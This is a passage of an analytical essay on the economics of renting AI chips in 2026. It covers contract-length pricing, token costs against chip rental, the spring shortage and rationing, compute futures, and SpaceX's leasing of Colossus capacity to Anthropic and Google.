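Large customers pay less per hour mainly because they commit for years. *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compares what data centre companies earn per megawatt each year under contracts of different lengths. SemiAnalysis equates 50 megawatts with about 24,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, or 480 per megawatt. Dividing the yearly earnings per megawatt by 480 chips and the 8,760 hours in a year gives an approximate hourly rent for each chip.

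| Commitment | Yearly revenue per megawatt | Approximate rent per GPU-hour |
|---|---|---|
| Three to six months, CoreWeave | about $40 million | $9.50 |
| Ninety days' notice after an initial period, SpaceX (estimate by the bank HSBC) | $22–50 million | $5.20–11.90 |
| Three years, IREN | over $20 million | over $4.80 |
| Five years, IREN to Nvidia | $18.2–18.7 million | $4.30–4.40 |
| Five years, Nscale's average | $13.45 million | $3.20 |
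| Five years, IREN to Microsoft | $9.7 million | $2.30 |

By this estimate, a customer who commits for a few months pays about four times as much per hour as Microsoft does. The conversion is rough, because the companies may use different chips and count megawatts differently. Some of the gap may also come from timing, if companies signed the cheaper contracts before rents rose. But the $9.50 figure is close to the late November prices for Blackwell chips, so the conversion can't be far off for short rentals.

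Cape Fear Advisors puts the cost of building a data centre, spread over five years, at $8.6 million to $11.4 million per megawatt. That is $2.00 to $2.70 per GPU-hour on the same conversion, before electricity and staff. A company that built early and rents by the month in 2026 therefore earns far more than its chips cost. One that buys today may do less well, because it can't count on these rents lasting five years.

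The long contract wouldn't help most small actors even if they could get it. Eight chips for five years at $2.30 an hour cost about $800,000, and a research group that needs them for two weeks would leave them idle for the rest of the contract. Short-term renters pay a higher rate partly so that they can stop when they are done. Start-ups that signed long contracts during the shortage are now trying to sublet their chips.

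Silicon Data told SiliconANGLE (2026) in April that long contracts sometimes cost more than on-demand rental, because some companies were so worried about future supply that they paid above the going rate to secure it. List prices were also of little use that spring, because the cheap on-demand machines had all been taken.

Small orders can also cost more per chip. According to the Liberty Times' account of a SemiAnalysis report to institutional clients, SpaceX charged $15 to $15.50 an hour per chip for small Blackwell clusters until November, then cut the price to between $10 and $12, close to what Anthropic, Google and other large customers pay. If the bulk price is $10 to $12, the old premium for a small order was between 25% ($15 against $12) and 55% ($15.50 against $10), or 39% at the midpoints of the two price ranges. SpaceX hasn't publicly confirmed the cut.

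With a 39% premium, a small customer got 28% less computing for the same money. At those midpoints, $10,000 bought about 656 GPU-hours instead of 909. Some of the premium presumably covered real costs, such as finding many customers, checking whether they could pay and filling the gaps between rentals. But SpaceX removed nearly all of it within weeks, which would be unlikely if costs were the main reason for it, so most of the premium seems to have come from scarcity.

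### From dollars to tokens

At Silicon Data's November price of $3.10 an hour for an H100, $10,000 buys 3,226 GPU-hours. The largest open-weight models don't fit in the memory of a single H100, so the renter typically needs a machine with eight. Such a machine costs $24.80 an hour, so $10,000 rents one for almost 17 days.

A machine's output depends heavily on how many requests it handles at the same time. To produce a token, a chip has to fetch the relevant parts of the model from its memory, and with only one request, it spends most of its time waiting for them. With a hundred requests, it can often use the same data for many of them before fetching more. A machine that handles one request at a time may therefore run constantly while producing only a small fraction of the tokens it could.

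The cost of a million tokens on rented chips is

*C* = 1,000,000 · *r* / (3,600 · *s* · *u*).

Here *r* is the hourly rent of one chip, *s* is the number of tokens per second it handles when fully loaded, and *u* is utilisation, the fraction of this capacity that the renter uses. The 3,600 converts hours into seconds. Suppose *s* is 2,000 tokens a second, counting both the tokens the model reads and those it writes. This speed is illustrative, and real speeds vary several-fold with the model, the software and the length of the requests.

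| Utilisation | Cost per million tokens | Tokens for $10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $0.43 | 23.2 billion |
| 66% | $0.65 | 15.4 billion |
| 50% | $0.86 | 11.6 billion |
| 20% | $2.15 | 4.6 billion |
| 10% | $4.31 | 2.3 billion |

With model access, the renter doesn't pay for idle time. Silicon Data's average price for model access was $0.65 per million tokens on 21 November, so $10,000 would buy 15.4 billion tokens. In this example, renting chips is cheaper only if the renter keeps them at least two-thirds loaded, day and night. A start-up whose customers are all in similar time zones would struggle to do that because demand would drop at night.

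Renters can also make the comparison without assuming a speed, by calculating how fast a chip must run to break even. An H100 at $3.10 an hour has to process 4.8 million tokens an hour to match a price of $0.65 per million. That is an average of 1,325 tokens a second over the whole rental, including idle time. A B200 at $6.94 an hour needs nearly 3,000. Anyone thinking of renting can test in an afternoon whether their own software reaches these speeds.

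The $0.65 is Silicon Data's average across more than 200 open models and more than 120 proprietary ones, weighted by how much people use them, so it falls when customers move to cheaper models, even if no provider changes its prices. Open-weight models probably cost less than the average, which would make renting chips to run one look worse. The best proprietary models can cost far more. In the spring, SemiAnalysis, whose staff rely heavily on Anthropic's Claude Code, was paying about $5 per million tokens for its AI tools. At that price, $10,000 buys only 2 billion tokens.

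The average price is also changing quickly. It dropped from $0.79 to $0.65 in the week to 21 November. EconoTimes' *Paid AI Model Use Climbed 79% as Average Prices Fell in November* (2026) reports that the average price of paid models, weighted by use, fell 39% over the month. Customers used 79% more tokens than in October but spent only 8% more.

*AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* (Phillips, 2026) attributes the cheaper tokens to open models and to a price war between OpenAI and Anthropic. Since chip rents had risen over the year, Phillips concludes that AI companies' running costs exceed what they can charge, and that the gap is growing. This seems too quick about costs, because a developer with a five-year contract doesn't pay the November rent, and better software or a smaller model can get more tokens from the same chip. But if providers are selling below cost, their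 investors are paying for part of every small customer's reasoning, and that can't go on indefinitely.

For now, a small actor who wants answers from a standard model will usually do better buying tokens than renting chips. Renting chips is more attractive if the actor has modified the model or doesn't want to send its data to a model provider. It can also suit inference scaling. For example, someone who wants a model to attempt one mathematics problem thousands of times can run many attempts at once, keep the machine fully loaded until the job is done, and then return it.

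### From tokens to solved problems

A routine request that uses 50,000 tokens costs about three cents at the average price, so $10,000 pays for about 300,000 requests. The same budget would pay for ten difficult tasks such as the browser attacks that Bogaart and colleagues describe, which cost about $1,000 each. Two years earlier, no available model could carry out such an attack, so no amount of rented compute would have been enough.

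For problems where a computer can check the answer, one can estimate how far a budget goes by treating each attempt as a separate draw. If an attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

Let each attempt use 200,000 tokens, which cost 13 cents at $0.65 per million. The renter wants a 95% chance of solving the problem.

| Chance that one attempt succeeds | Attempts needed | Cost | Problems that $10,000 covers |
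|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | $39 | 257 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | $389 | 25 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | $3,894 | 2 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 | $38,944 | none |

A small budget can therefore buy quite a lot of reasoning. It can solve a couple of problems that the model fails 9,999 times out of 10,000, which someone who saw only one attempt would assume it couldn't solve. In the last row, the whole $10,000 buys about 77,000 attempts and a 54% chance of success. On problems this hard or harder, a richer actor has an advantage even when there is only one to solve.

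Treating attempts as separate draws is generous. If a problem needs an idea that the model never has, the ten-thousandth attempt will fail for the same reason as the first, which could produce the plateau that Ord describes. A plateau could even narrow the gap between rich and poor, because if spending more than $5,000 doesn't improve the answer, a company with billions of dollars can't buy a better one by running the same model for longer. The calculation also assumes that checking answers takes little work, but a correct proof among 3,000 wrong ones is of little use to someone who has to read them all.

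The small budget rents far less computing than a large AI company uses. Anthropic's spending of nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 is about $3.3 billion a month, or 330,000 times the small budget. The Colossus 1 data centre, where Anthropic rents from SpaceX, has more than 220,000 Nvidia chips according to the Liberty Times, enough to supply the small budget's 3,226 GPU-hours in less than a minute. Anthropic can't use all its computing on problems it chooses, because much of it goes to training new models and answering customers. But even 1% of its monthly spending would cover 3,300 problems at $10,000 each. A start-up with $3 million could cover 300 problems at that rate before its money ran out.

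Running more reasoning also helps a company find out which problems are worth the money. Suppose $1,000 of reasoning could answer one open question in a hundred, but nobody can tell in advance which one. A company that spends $10 million, or 0.3% of Anthropic's monthly bill, can try 10,000 questions and expect to answer about 100. A renter with $10,000 can try ten, and has just under a 10% chance of answering any.

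## Who gets served when there are not enough chips?

Listed rental prices help a small actor only if chips are available at those prices. In the spring of 2026, many companies that rent out AI chips had none left, even for customers willing to pay the going rate. The chips went mostly to companies that already held them, or that could commit to several years and pay part of the bill in advance. Hourly and weekly rentals, which suit small actors best, sold out. By late November the shortage had eased, and some renters were trying to get rid of capacity.

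### Why a shortage turns into refusals

Providers seldom change their posted prices for on-demand chips, so in a shortage the rent doesn't rise to balance supply and demand as it does in the textbook account. Suppose a provider has 1,000 chips at $2.50 an hour, and customers want exactly 1,000 at that price. Demand then grows, so that at a price of *p* dollars they want 3,000 − 400*p*. At $2.50 they now want 2,000 chips, twice as many as the provider has. A price of $5 would bring demand back to 1,000. Until the provider charges that much, the chips go to whoever comes first, and a customer who would pay $4 may lose out to one who would pay only $2.60.

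Queuing for chips can help people with little money if the queue treats everyone alike. A poor research group that gets no chips at $5 has the same chance as everyone else in the queue at $2.50. But providers of AI chips had reasons to prefer some customers to others.

On-demand customers also tend to be served last. SemiAnalysis describes short-term rental as, in many cases, whatever is left over from longer contracts, although a few providers such as Runpod and Lambda specialise in it. A small rise in contract demand can therefore take most of the on-demand supply. If a provider has 900 chips under contract and 100 for rent by the hour, and its contract customers take 10% more, or 90 chips, only 10 remain for hourly rental.

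Nobody can cover a chip shortage with compute saved from earlier. Larsen, Littman and colleagues (2026) note in *Great Question. Let’s Break It Down* that compute can't be stored. An hour that a chip spends idle on Sunday can't be used on Monday.

Renters add to the shortage by holding on to chips they don't currently need. Keeping an on-demand chip idle for a week at $2.50 an hour costs $420. If a renter that gave up the chip would have a 2% chance of not getting it back, keeping it is worth the money only if going without would cost more than $21,000. At a 50% chance, that threshold falls to $840. Each renter who holds on makes chips harder to find, which gives the others more reason to do the same. SemiAnalysis called the result a run on GPUs, and it works much like a bank run.

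Providers favour long commitments partly because their lenders do. According to Contrary Research, which studies companies for investors, most compute is sold under long "take-or-pay" contracts, in which the customer pays whether or not it uses the chips. A neocloud can't get financing until it has signed such contracts, and many customers won't sign until they have seen the chips in a building. Hyperscalers build with their own money, so they are presumably freer to rent by the hour.

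Five-year contracts are especially attractive to a neocloud. SemiAnalysis notes that the provider can take out a loan of the same length and avoid most of the risk that rents will fall. It also negotiates only a few large deals instead of dozens of small ones. A small, short-term customer, such as a university that wants eight chips for two weeks, offers neither advantage.

### The shortage of 2026

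Companies took most of the remaining spare capacity in January and February, and by March SemiAnalysis found it nearly impossible to rent an H100, H200 or B200 for any length of time. On-demand capacity was sold out for every type of chip, and the renters who had it would not give it up. The firm tried to find 64 H100s or H200s, which normally means eight machines. Half the providers it asked had nothing, and most said they had no chips of that generation coming off contract.

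The wait for new Blackwell installations stretched into June and July, and buyers had already booked all the capacity due to come online until August or September. Large AI developers were renewing their contracts on older chips, so those machines didn't return to the market. These developers had also begun to compete for contracts of less than four years, which smaller companies normally use.

SemiAnalysis checks its monthly survey against data from completed deals. It also helps AI developers find chips to rent, so it saw some of the refusals first-hand. This work gives it a conflict of interest, because its price data and contacts are worth more when chips are hard to find. The survey also collects the prices of contracts, so it misses customers who asked everywhere and got nothing.

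The evidence of refusals therefore comes mainly from the firm's own enquiries, and the firm doesn't say how many providers it asked. A survey of about a hundred participants also can't establish its claim that the whole market was booked until late summer, because so many deals are private.

*The Beginning of Scarcity in AI* (Tunguz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, as saying that the company was giving up projects for lack of compute. Oracle was turning customers away well before 2026. In March 2025, according to remarks by technology executives that Tunguz collected, Oracle's Safra Catz said the company was still "waving off customers" or giving them later dates. That October, Microsoft's Satya Nadella described a different bottleneck, saying the company could have chips in stock but no finished building to plug them into.

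Executives like investors to hear that demand exceeds supply, so a change in contract terms is better evidence than a remark of this kind.

### Minimum terms, deposits and quotas

In the spring, CoreWeave raised its prices by 20% and its minimum contract from one year to three, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Tunguz cites. SemiAnalysis reports that some of the largest neoclouds had stopped selling single machines. The table shows what different minimums would cost at $2.35 per GPU-hour, SemiAnalysis' March price for a one-year H100 contract. Actual weekly rates would be higher.

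| Smallest purchase the provider allows | Total cost |
|---|---|
| One machine (8 chips) for a week | $3,200 |
| One machine for a year | $165,000 |
| One machine for three years | $494,000 |
| Eight machines for a year | $1.3 million |
| Eight machines for three years | $4.0 million |

A 20% price increase adds about $33,000 to the cost of renting one machine for a year. Raising the minimum term from one year to three adds $329,000. A start-up with $3 million could afford eight machines for one year, but not for three years.

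Providers also asked for more money in advance. SemiAnalysis reports that start-ups and smaller AI laboratories were signing for more than four years and prepaying over 20%, which had been unusual even for contracts of that length. At $2.35 an hour, 64 chips for four years cost $5.3 million, so the customer would prepay more than $1 million. A deposit protects the provider if a young company fails, but it also puts a company with rich investors ahead of one with a better use for the chips.

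Quotas disadvantage new customers more than poor ones. A cloud company limits how many chips an account can use at once, and new customers typically start with a low limit and must request increases. There are good reasons for this, including preventing fraud and keeping careless customers from running up enormous bills. But in a shortage, a provider that grants increases cautiously also decides who waits. Cerebral Valley's *GPU clouds everywhere are sold out* profiles Shadeform, a marketplace that combines the offerings of more than 30 clouds and advertises access without quotas. This may save a small renter days of applications, but it can't help much when all of those clouds are full.

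Providers can ration spot capacity even after a customer has started using it. They can take the machine back when they want it for someone else, often with two minutes' warning or less. Customers who bid $14 an hour for spot B200s in the spring were paying a high price and could still lose the machines.

### Limits on model access

Someone who buys tokens doesn't have to find chips, but a shortage still affects them through rate limits. Providers usually limit how many tokens or requests a customer can send per minute, and often raise the limit for customers who spend more.

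These rate limits hardly matter to a person asking one question at a time, but they can matter a lot for inference scaling. The problem that needed 2,995 attempts of 200,000 tokens each, at a total cost of $389, would take five hours with a limit of 2 million tokens a minute and 50 hours with a limit of 200,000. A customer who wants to spend $10,000 this way would need more than seven weeks at the lower limit. A large company with a high enough limit could finish the same work in an afternoon, even if both pay the same price per token.

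A provider can also tighten its limits at peak hours or charge extra for priority. Peak-hour limits do little harm to customers who can wait until night, when some chips would otherwise be idle. Paid priority is harder on small actors, because customers who can't afford it wait longer for their answers, even if the advertised price per token doesn't change.

The strictest method is to choose which customers get access. Tunguz says that by April Anthropic had limited its newest model to roughly forty organisations, because of both capacity and security. Outsiders can't easily tell how much each reason counted, and a company worried about misuse would restrict a powerful model even if it had chips to spare. Tunguz expected providers to reserve their best models for profitable or strategic customers and give everyone else slower service. He is an investor and wrote this when the shortage was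 near its worst. In the same post, he cites a Bank of America projection that demand would exceed supply through 2029. That projection looked much less certain once providers had unsold servers in November.

### Who lost

Start-ups that wanted dozens of chips were in an especially awkward position, because they needed more than one machine but less than a five-year contract. At an event held by The Information, Roman Chernin, a co-founder of Nebius, said that start-ups in an earlier shortage of H100s had signed "crazy three- and four-year deals" without knowing whether they would exist for that long. The 2026 shortage put start-ups under the same pressure to sign long contracts.

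A start-up that refused the long contract might get no chips, and one that signed was still paying the spring price when long leases became cheaper in November.

During the shortage, some renters sublet parts of their clusters. Coase's argument relies on this kind of bargain, which moves chips to people who value them more, whatever contract length the owner prefers. But the subtenant's supply is fragile, because it depends on the original renter staying in business and on the owner allowing the sublease.

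The effect on universities has to be inferred largely from the contract terms. A grant usually pays for one project, so a research group can't commit to three years of rent for chips it needs for a month. A university with its own cluster was better protected, because it could keep using the machines it had already bought. For a small actor, this protection from shortages is perhaps the clearest advantage of owning chips over renting them, and it has little to do with price.

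The shortage affected some open-source developers more than others. SemiAnalysis names demand for open-weight models as one cause of the long wait for Blackwell chips, so the companies that host those models were evidently getting some. Anyone who could use a hosted model benefited, but a volunteer group that wanted to train its own had to compete for machines.

Training is harder to fit around a shortage than inference. When many chips train a model together, they have to exchange results constantly, so they need fast connections and must all be available at once. Inference that makes many independent attempts at one problem doesn't have these requirements, so a renter can split the attempts between clouds and pause them when machines are scarce during the day.

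Interruptions show how large the difference can be. Suppose a provider has a 5% chance of taking back any given spot machine in any given hour. Someone running separate attempts on eight machines loses about 5% of the work in progress each hour. If the eight machines are training one model and the loss of any of them stops the run, the chance of getting through an hour is

0.95⁸ ≈ 0.66,

so the run stops about one hour in three. With 64 machines, it gets through fewer than 4% of hours. Saving the model frequently limits the damage, and some training software can continue with fewer machines, but a large training run on spot machines is still a poor prospect.

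A small actor that only wants inference can use capacity that a training team would reject. The neoclouds that stopped selling single machines took away part of this advantage, because such a renter often needs only one.

### Reservations and futures

The simplest protection is to book ahead. Amazon sells short reservations called Capacity Blocks, which assure a customer of machines for a set period without a multi-year contract. VEXXHOST, which sells alternatives to the large clouds, reports that in early January Amazon raised the price of a machine with eight H200s by 15% in most regions, from $34.61 to $39.80 an hour. Even at the new price, two days cost only about $1,900. A small actor that knows when it will need chips may do much better with a reservation than by hoping a machine is available. However, it has to find an open date, and research rarely runs on schedule.

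The US government has proposed a broader remedy. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended improving the financial market for compute so that start-ups and academics could get large-scale access. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US futures markets, cites this recommendation in its *Request for Comment on the Listing of Compute Derivatives Contracts* (2026).

A future is a standard contract, traded on an exchange, that fixes a price for a later date. The exchange company CME Group planned to introduce two compute futures on 5 October 2026, one based on H100 rents and one on B200 rents. According to CME Group's *Initial Listing of Two (2) Compute Futures Contracts* (2026), each covers 730 GPU-hours, or one chip for an average month, and buyers could fix prices up to three years ahead. The contracts pay out money rather than delivering chips.

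Suppose a research group plans to use eight H100s for a month next spring and buys eight contracts at $3.10 an hour. If the index of rents has risen to $4.10 by then, the contracts pay

8 × 730 × $1 = $5,840,

which covers the increase in rent if the group's own provider has also added a dollar. If the provider has added $1.50, the group is $2,920 short. EconoTimes' *Hyperliquid Policy Center Urges CFTC to Permit AI Compute Futures* (2026) makes the general point that an index can move differently from the rent a particular company pays, since rents depend on the chip, the place and the terms.

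If every provider refuses the group, it has $5,840 but no chips to run its model on. The payout isn't assured either, because it depends on how the index is built. An index of posted on-demand prices could stay flat while machines sold out, so a contract based on it would pay nothing. SemiAnalysis' index of one-year H100 contracts rose by 65 cents between October 2025 and March 2026, so a contract based on that index would have paid out. CME's contracts use Silicon Data's index, so their value in a shortage would depend on how quickly that index rises.

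The futures could still help small renters indirectly. Lenders insist on long contracts because they fear that rents will fall. If a neocloud could lock in its rents by selling futures, it could show lenders a predictable income and still rent its chips out by the month. To cover 1,000 chips for three years, it would need to sell 36,000 contracts, worth about $131 million at $5 an hour. That requires a large market, and a neocloud that can earn more from one five-year tenant may not bother.

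The regulated futures aren't trading for now. The Information's *Wall Street’s GPU Futures Push Stalls at the CFTC* reported that CME's contracts, then under CFTC review, would miss their October launch. The review was due to end on 9 November, but 金融界's *华尔街AI算力期货梦再受挫！美国监管机构推迟批准，首批交易至少等到2027年* (2026) relays a Financial Times report that the regulator had decided to add at least another 60 days, which would rule out trading before 2027. *Compute Desk raises $45m to build clearing infrastructure for compute futures* (Srinivasan, 2026) reports that other exchanges, including Nodal and Architect, were still seeking approval on 18 November.

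The CFTC is hesitant because of how companies rent chips. In its preliminary view, they negotiate most rents privately, and prices vary greatly between providers, regions and contracts. Some indexes use rates that providers post. A large provider might then be able to move an index by changing its posted rate, or by keeping its chips off the venue where the index collects prices. The regulator asks how an exchange could detect or prevent this, and whether futures might change how providers allocate capacity among their customers.

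People can bet on rents on the prediction markets Kalshi and Polymarket. *Kalshi’s CEO is racing to build a futures market* (Roberts, 2026) describes a Kalshi contract that cost 30 cents in early August and would pay $1 if the H200's average rent for the month exceeded $5. The research group could have bought 5,840 of these contracts for $1,752 and received $5,840 if the average rent exceeded $5. But the bet is crude insurance, because the group would have received the same amount whether the average was $5.01 or $8.

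These markets are also very small. Through 27 July, Kalshi's GPU markets had traded $4.4 million and Polymarket's $285,000. Two days before a contract closed, its price was typically about 10% away from the final result. Kalshi also publishes curves of expected future rents. Finance Magnates' *Kalshi Extends Its Exchange Model to GPU Pricing* explains that nobody can trade the curves, but companies can use them in negotiating private deals. A small renter could at least use one to judge whether a three-year offer is reasonable.

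### Public compute

Governments can also give researchers computing time directly. In January 2024 the US National Science Foundation began a pilot of the National AI Research Resource, through which researchers apply for computing contributed by public agencies and companies. Unlike futures, the program gives successful applicants access to machines, and applicants don't have to outbid companies to get it.

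Public allocation is also rationing. A committee decides who gets chips, and it may prefer established researchers or safe projects. Start-ups may not qualify, and applications take time, which is a drawback when a group wants to follow up a result next week.

If the government rents chips during a shortage to give researchers free access, it takes most of those chips from other renters and barely increases the total supply. If it buys chips before the shortage, researchers have machines that no provider can hold back for a better customer.

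## Why do some owners rent chips to their rivals while others keep them?

A small actor can rent only the chips that owners are willing to offer, and in 2026 owners differed widely in how much they offered. SpaceX rented hundreds of thousands of chips to companies whose AI models compete with its own. Microsoft met the needs of its own products before offering cloud customers the rest. Neoclouds rented out nearly everything they had. Most of these choices depended on how much each owner could earn by using the chips itself. Fear of helping a competitor seems to have mattered less than it might in theory.

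### How SpaceX became a landlord

Elon Musk's AI company xAI built the Colossus data centres around Memphis, Tennessee, to train and run its own Grok models. SpaceX took over xAI in February 2026 and sold shares to the public that June. In its prospectus, SpaceX says it got the first part of Colossus running in 122 days, and argues that owning its data centres lets it develop models faster and at lower cost. But Free Malaysia Today's *Musk defends AI ambitions as IPO reveals trouble* (2026) reports that xAI and the social network X, which had merged, made an operating loss of $6.4 billion on revenue of $3.2 billion. More than 50 researchers and engineers had left since the takeover.

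On 6 May, Anthropic announced that it would use all the capacity of Colossus 1, the older site, which had more than 220,000 Nvidia chips. Musk had called Anthropic "evil" three months before (Roytburg, 2026). By June the deal also covered part of the newer Colossus 2, bringing the total to about 325,000 chips for $1.25 billion a month. That is an average of about $5.27 per GPU-hour across old and new chips.

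The contract has grown since then. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compares the terms in SpaceX's June prospectus with those in Anthropic's October prospectus.

| | June 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly payment at full delivery | $1.25 billion | about $3.1 billion |
| Total over the contract | $43.75–46.25 billion | up to $120.5 billion |
| Either side can first give notice | about August 2026 | January and March 2027 |
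| Earliest end, after 90 days' notice | early November 2026 | early April and end of May 2027 |

The October column has two dates because two agreements with different terms now cover the chips. 凤凰网's *Anthropic与SpaceX签署最高845亿美元算力协议，可提前90天发通知解除* (2026) cites a Reuters report that put the maximum at $84.5 billion in late September, so Anthropic apparently added about $36 billion within weeks.

Anthropic expected SpaceX to deliver the last of the capacity in December and was paying much less than the full rate before then. In the third quarter, SpaceX received about $5 billion, or $1.68 billion a month, from a "Customer B" that Bloomberg has identified as Anthropic. That was more than a third of SpaceX's total revenue, including rockets and satellite internet. SpaceX's AI division brought in $7.56 billion that quarter (Faisal, 2026, *Musk Admits SpaceX Is Falling Behind in AI*), so its sales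 to all other customers, including other chip rentals, came to only about $2.5 billion.

In June, Google agreed to pay SpaceX $920 million a month from October 2026 to June 2029 for about 110,000 Nvidia chips and related equipment, according to Reuters' *SpaceX lands Google AI compute deal after Anthropic pact ahead of IPO* (2026). That is about $11.46 per GPU-hour, more than twice Anthropic's June rate, although Anthropic's chips included many older ones. Bloomberg's *SpaceX Inks $30 Billion Computing Power Deal With Google* (2026) reports that Google could cancel if SpaceX failed to provide the chips by 30 September. In November the New York Times put Google's payments somewhat lower, at about $800 million a month. Musk has since said that Google wants more capacity, but *Musk Says Google Wants More SpaceX Compute* (Kowalski, 2026) notes that from 2027 Google can end the deal on 90 days'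 notice.

In late November, SemiAnalysis told its clients that Anthropic would not renew its lease on about 50,000 H200s. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, relays that SpaceX was offering these chips to new tenants for early 2027 at about $5 an hour, 23% below the market rate. Renting out all of them at that price would bring in only about $180 million a month, or 6% of what Anthropic expects to pay at full delivery. Anthropic therefore seems to be replacing old chips with newer ones rather than cutting back.

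### Musk's reasons

In May, Musk presented the lease as a reward for good behaviour. The software developer Simon Willison quotes posts in which Musk says he spent time with senior Anthropic staff and was impressed by their efforts to make Claude good for humanity. Musk compared the lease to SpaceX's launches of competitors' satellites, which he said were fairly priced. He also claimed the right to reclaim the chips if Anthropic's AI harmed humanity. Euronews (2026) notes that this condition was missing from the companies' press release and that nobody had confirmed it was in the contract.

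The Standard's *Musk says SpaceX agreed only six month Colossus AI lease to Anthropic* reports that Musk called the deal a 180-day lease with 90 days' notice after that, and said SpaceX had asked for the short term. He promised not to leave Anthropic stranded, but said SpaceX might need the chips back if compute became very scarce. The prospectus similarly describes the contracts as a way to earn money from unused capacity while keeping the option of using it for SpaceX's own projects.

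SpaceX told the US securities regulator in June that if Anthropic left, it could easily find other tenants or use the chips itself. This claim should carry little weight, because SpaceX was arguing against having to file the contracts in full. US rules require a company to file any ordinary business contract on which its business substantially depends. SpaceX cited the ease of replacing Anthropic and the 90-day exit to argue that its business did not substantially depend on these contracts. It has since given up some of that flexibility, because under the October terms neither side can give notice until 2027.

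Musk was blunter with his staff, according to a New York Times account relayed in *Elon Musk Reportedly Told Staff SpaceX Is Falling Behind in AI* (Ehsan, 2026). He told them that "the only thing that matters for competitiveness is revenue per GPU, not benchmarks," and that a company that could not pay for its chips would go bankrupt or end up renting out computers. In August he had renamed an internal group chat "Sell compute because we can't compete". SpaceX did not comment on the report.

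The company also cut back its own AI products. In September it closed its AI companions project and moved engineers from Digital Optimus, an AI worker tool, to Grok's main features. In November it laid off around 60 people who worked on Grok Imagine, its image and video generator, according to The Information's *Elon Musk’s AI Group Guts Grok Video Generation Team*. Faisal reports that a small team stayed on to maintain the product. These cuts are better evidence of the company's priorities than anything Musk posted, because a company that valued chips most for its own products would be unlikely to dismiss the people who used them.

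When SpaceX signed the lease, analysts told Roytburg that the deal had little to do with Anthropic itself and a lot to do with the coming share sale, since investors would pay more for a company whose expensive chips were earning money. This would explain the timing, but SpaceX rented out much more capacity after the sale, so it can't be the whole explanation.

Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026) suggests that the lease also let Musk hurt Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, by strengthening OpenAI's main competitor. Economic models of selling to rivals usually include the damage the buyer will do to the seller. If part of that damage falls on a third company the seller wants weakened, the sale becomes more attractive. This was probably a bonus for Musk and not his main reason for the lease, since SpaceX later rented chips to Google as well.

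### Did SpaceX rent out only what it could not use?

Colossus 1 was hard to use for training. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that SpaceX had trouble connecting Colossus 1 to two other sites more than ten miles away. Signals between the sites took too long, the network equipment was ageing, and the chips came from several generations. According to Wccftech, Colossus 1 had H100s, H200s and about 30,000 of the newer GB200s.

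Mixing different chips slows training because every chip has to finish its share of one step before any can begin the next. If the older chips take two seconds for their share and the GB200s take one, the GB200s sit idle half the time. Engineers can give faster chips more work, but then they have to tune the software for every kind of chip at once. Tom's Hardware contrasts this with Colossus 2, where SpaceX uses only Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which finish each step at about the same time.

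For inference, the chips at a site don't all have to work in sync. A provider can send one customer's request to a group of H100s and another's to a group of GB200s, and neither has to wait for the other. The same site can therefore be worth more to a company serving millions of customers than to one that wants to train a single large model. When SpaceX rented the site out, the chips went to a company that could make better use of them, much as Coase's argument predicts.

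This explanation fits the May announcement quite well, but not what came later, because it implies that rivals can rent only an owner's cast-offs. By June, Anthropic's contract included around 100,000 chips beyond those in Colossus 1. Wccftech reports that from July SpaceX was also to collect $150 million a month from Reflection, an AI start-up, for GB300s in Colossus 2. These were among SpaceX's newest chips, in the data centre where it was training its next Grok model.

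SpaceX promised its rivals so many chips that it is hard to see the deals as a way to offload unwanted machines. Colossus 1 and 2 together held roughly 770,000 chips at the time, by Wccftech's figures, and SpaceX had promised about 435,000, equal to 56% of that total, to Anthropic and Google. However, SpaceX was still adding chips, and some of those promised to Google may not have arrived yet. Anthropic has since agreed to pay two and a half times as much.

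SpaceX is also building more computing capacity. It spent $16.4 billion on AI infrastructure in the third quarter, according to Faisal, and Ehsan reports that it plans to invest $74 billion in data centres in Arizona and Texas. Musk said in November that Anthropic would probably want another 10 gigawatts, several times what SpaceX had running. If SpaceX had simply bought too many chips, it would stop buying them, so it seems to have found that Anthropic would pay more for chips than SpaceX could earn by using them for Grok.

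"Could not use" may have described a commercial problem as much as a technical one. Engineers could presumably have found some work for 220,000 chips, such as giving Grok's users longer answers, but that work would have brought in little money if few people were paying for Grok. In the model in which an owner keeps chips until the next one earns less than the market rent, technical trouble and a shortage of customers have the same effect, because either makes the owner's own use less valuable.

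SpaceX also needs the rent. Once it delivers everything its three largest known tenants have ordered, they should pay it about $4.2 billion a month. It spent an average of about $5.5 billion a month on AI infrastructure in the third quarter. The Next Web's *Elon Musk said SpaceX will hit $1trn in revenue by 2030* reports that the AI division lost $1.26 billion in the second quarter, down from $2.47 billion in the first, as rental income began to arrive. If SpaceX took the chips back for Grok, it would have to replace the rent with money from elsewhere.

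An owner also has good reason to supply chips to a company it may buy, even when others would pay more, because it gains when that company does well. In April, SpaceX agreed to supply chips to Cursor, which makes software for programmers, and obtained an option to buy it for $60 billion in shares. SpaceX expected Cursor's data on how programmers work with AI to improve Grok. If SpaceX decided not to buy, it would owe Cursor $10 billion in fees. It later signed a merger agreement.

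### Owners with products of their own

Microsoft's cloud customers get the chips that remain after the company has met its own needs, according to its finance chief, Amy Hood. On an earnings call in January 2026, an analyst asked her why heavy spending on data centres wasn't producing faster growth at Azure, the company's cloud business. She answered that Microsoft first covers the growing use of its own products, such as Microsoft 365 Copilot and GitHub Copilot, and then the needs of its research teams. Azure's growth was 39%, and she said it would have exceeded 40% if Azure had received all the GPUs that Microsoft brought online in the previous two quarters.

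Hood had a reason to give this account, because investors would rather hear that Azure is short of chips than short of customers. "Exceeded 40%" is also only a lower limit, so nobody outside Microsoft can work out how many chips it kept. But the order of allocation she described means that outside customers absorb the whole shortfall when Microsoft's own needs grow faster than its supply. Suppose Microsoft's products and research use 40 of every 100 new chips. If their needs grow by a quarter, they take 50, and Azure's share drops from 60 to 50 even though its customers want as many chips as before.

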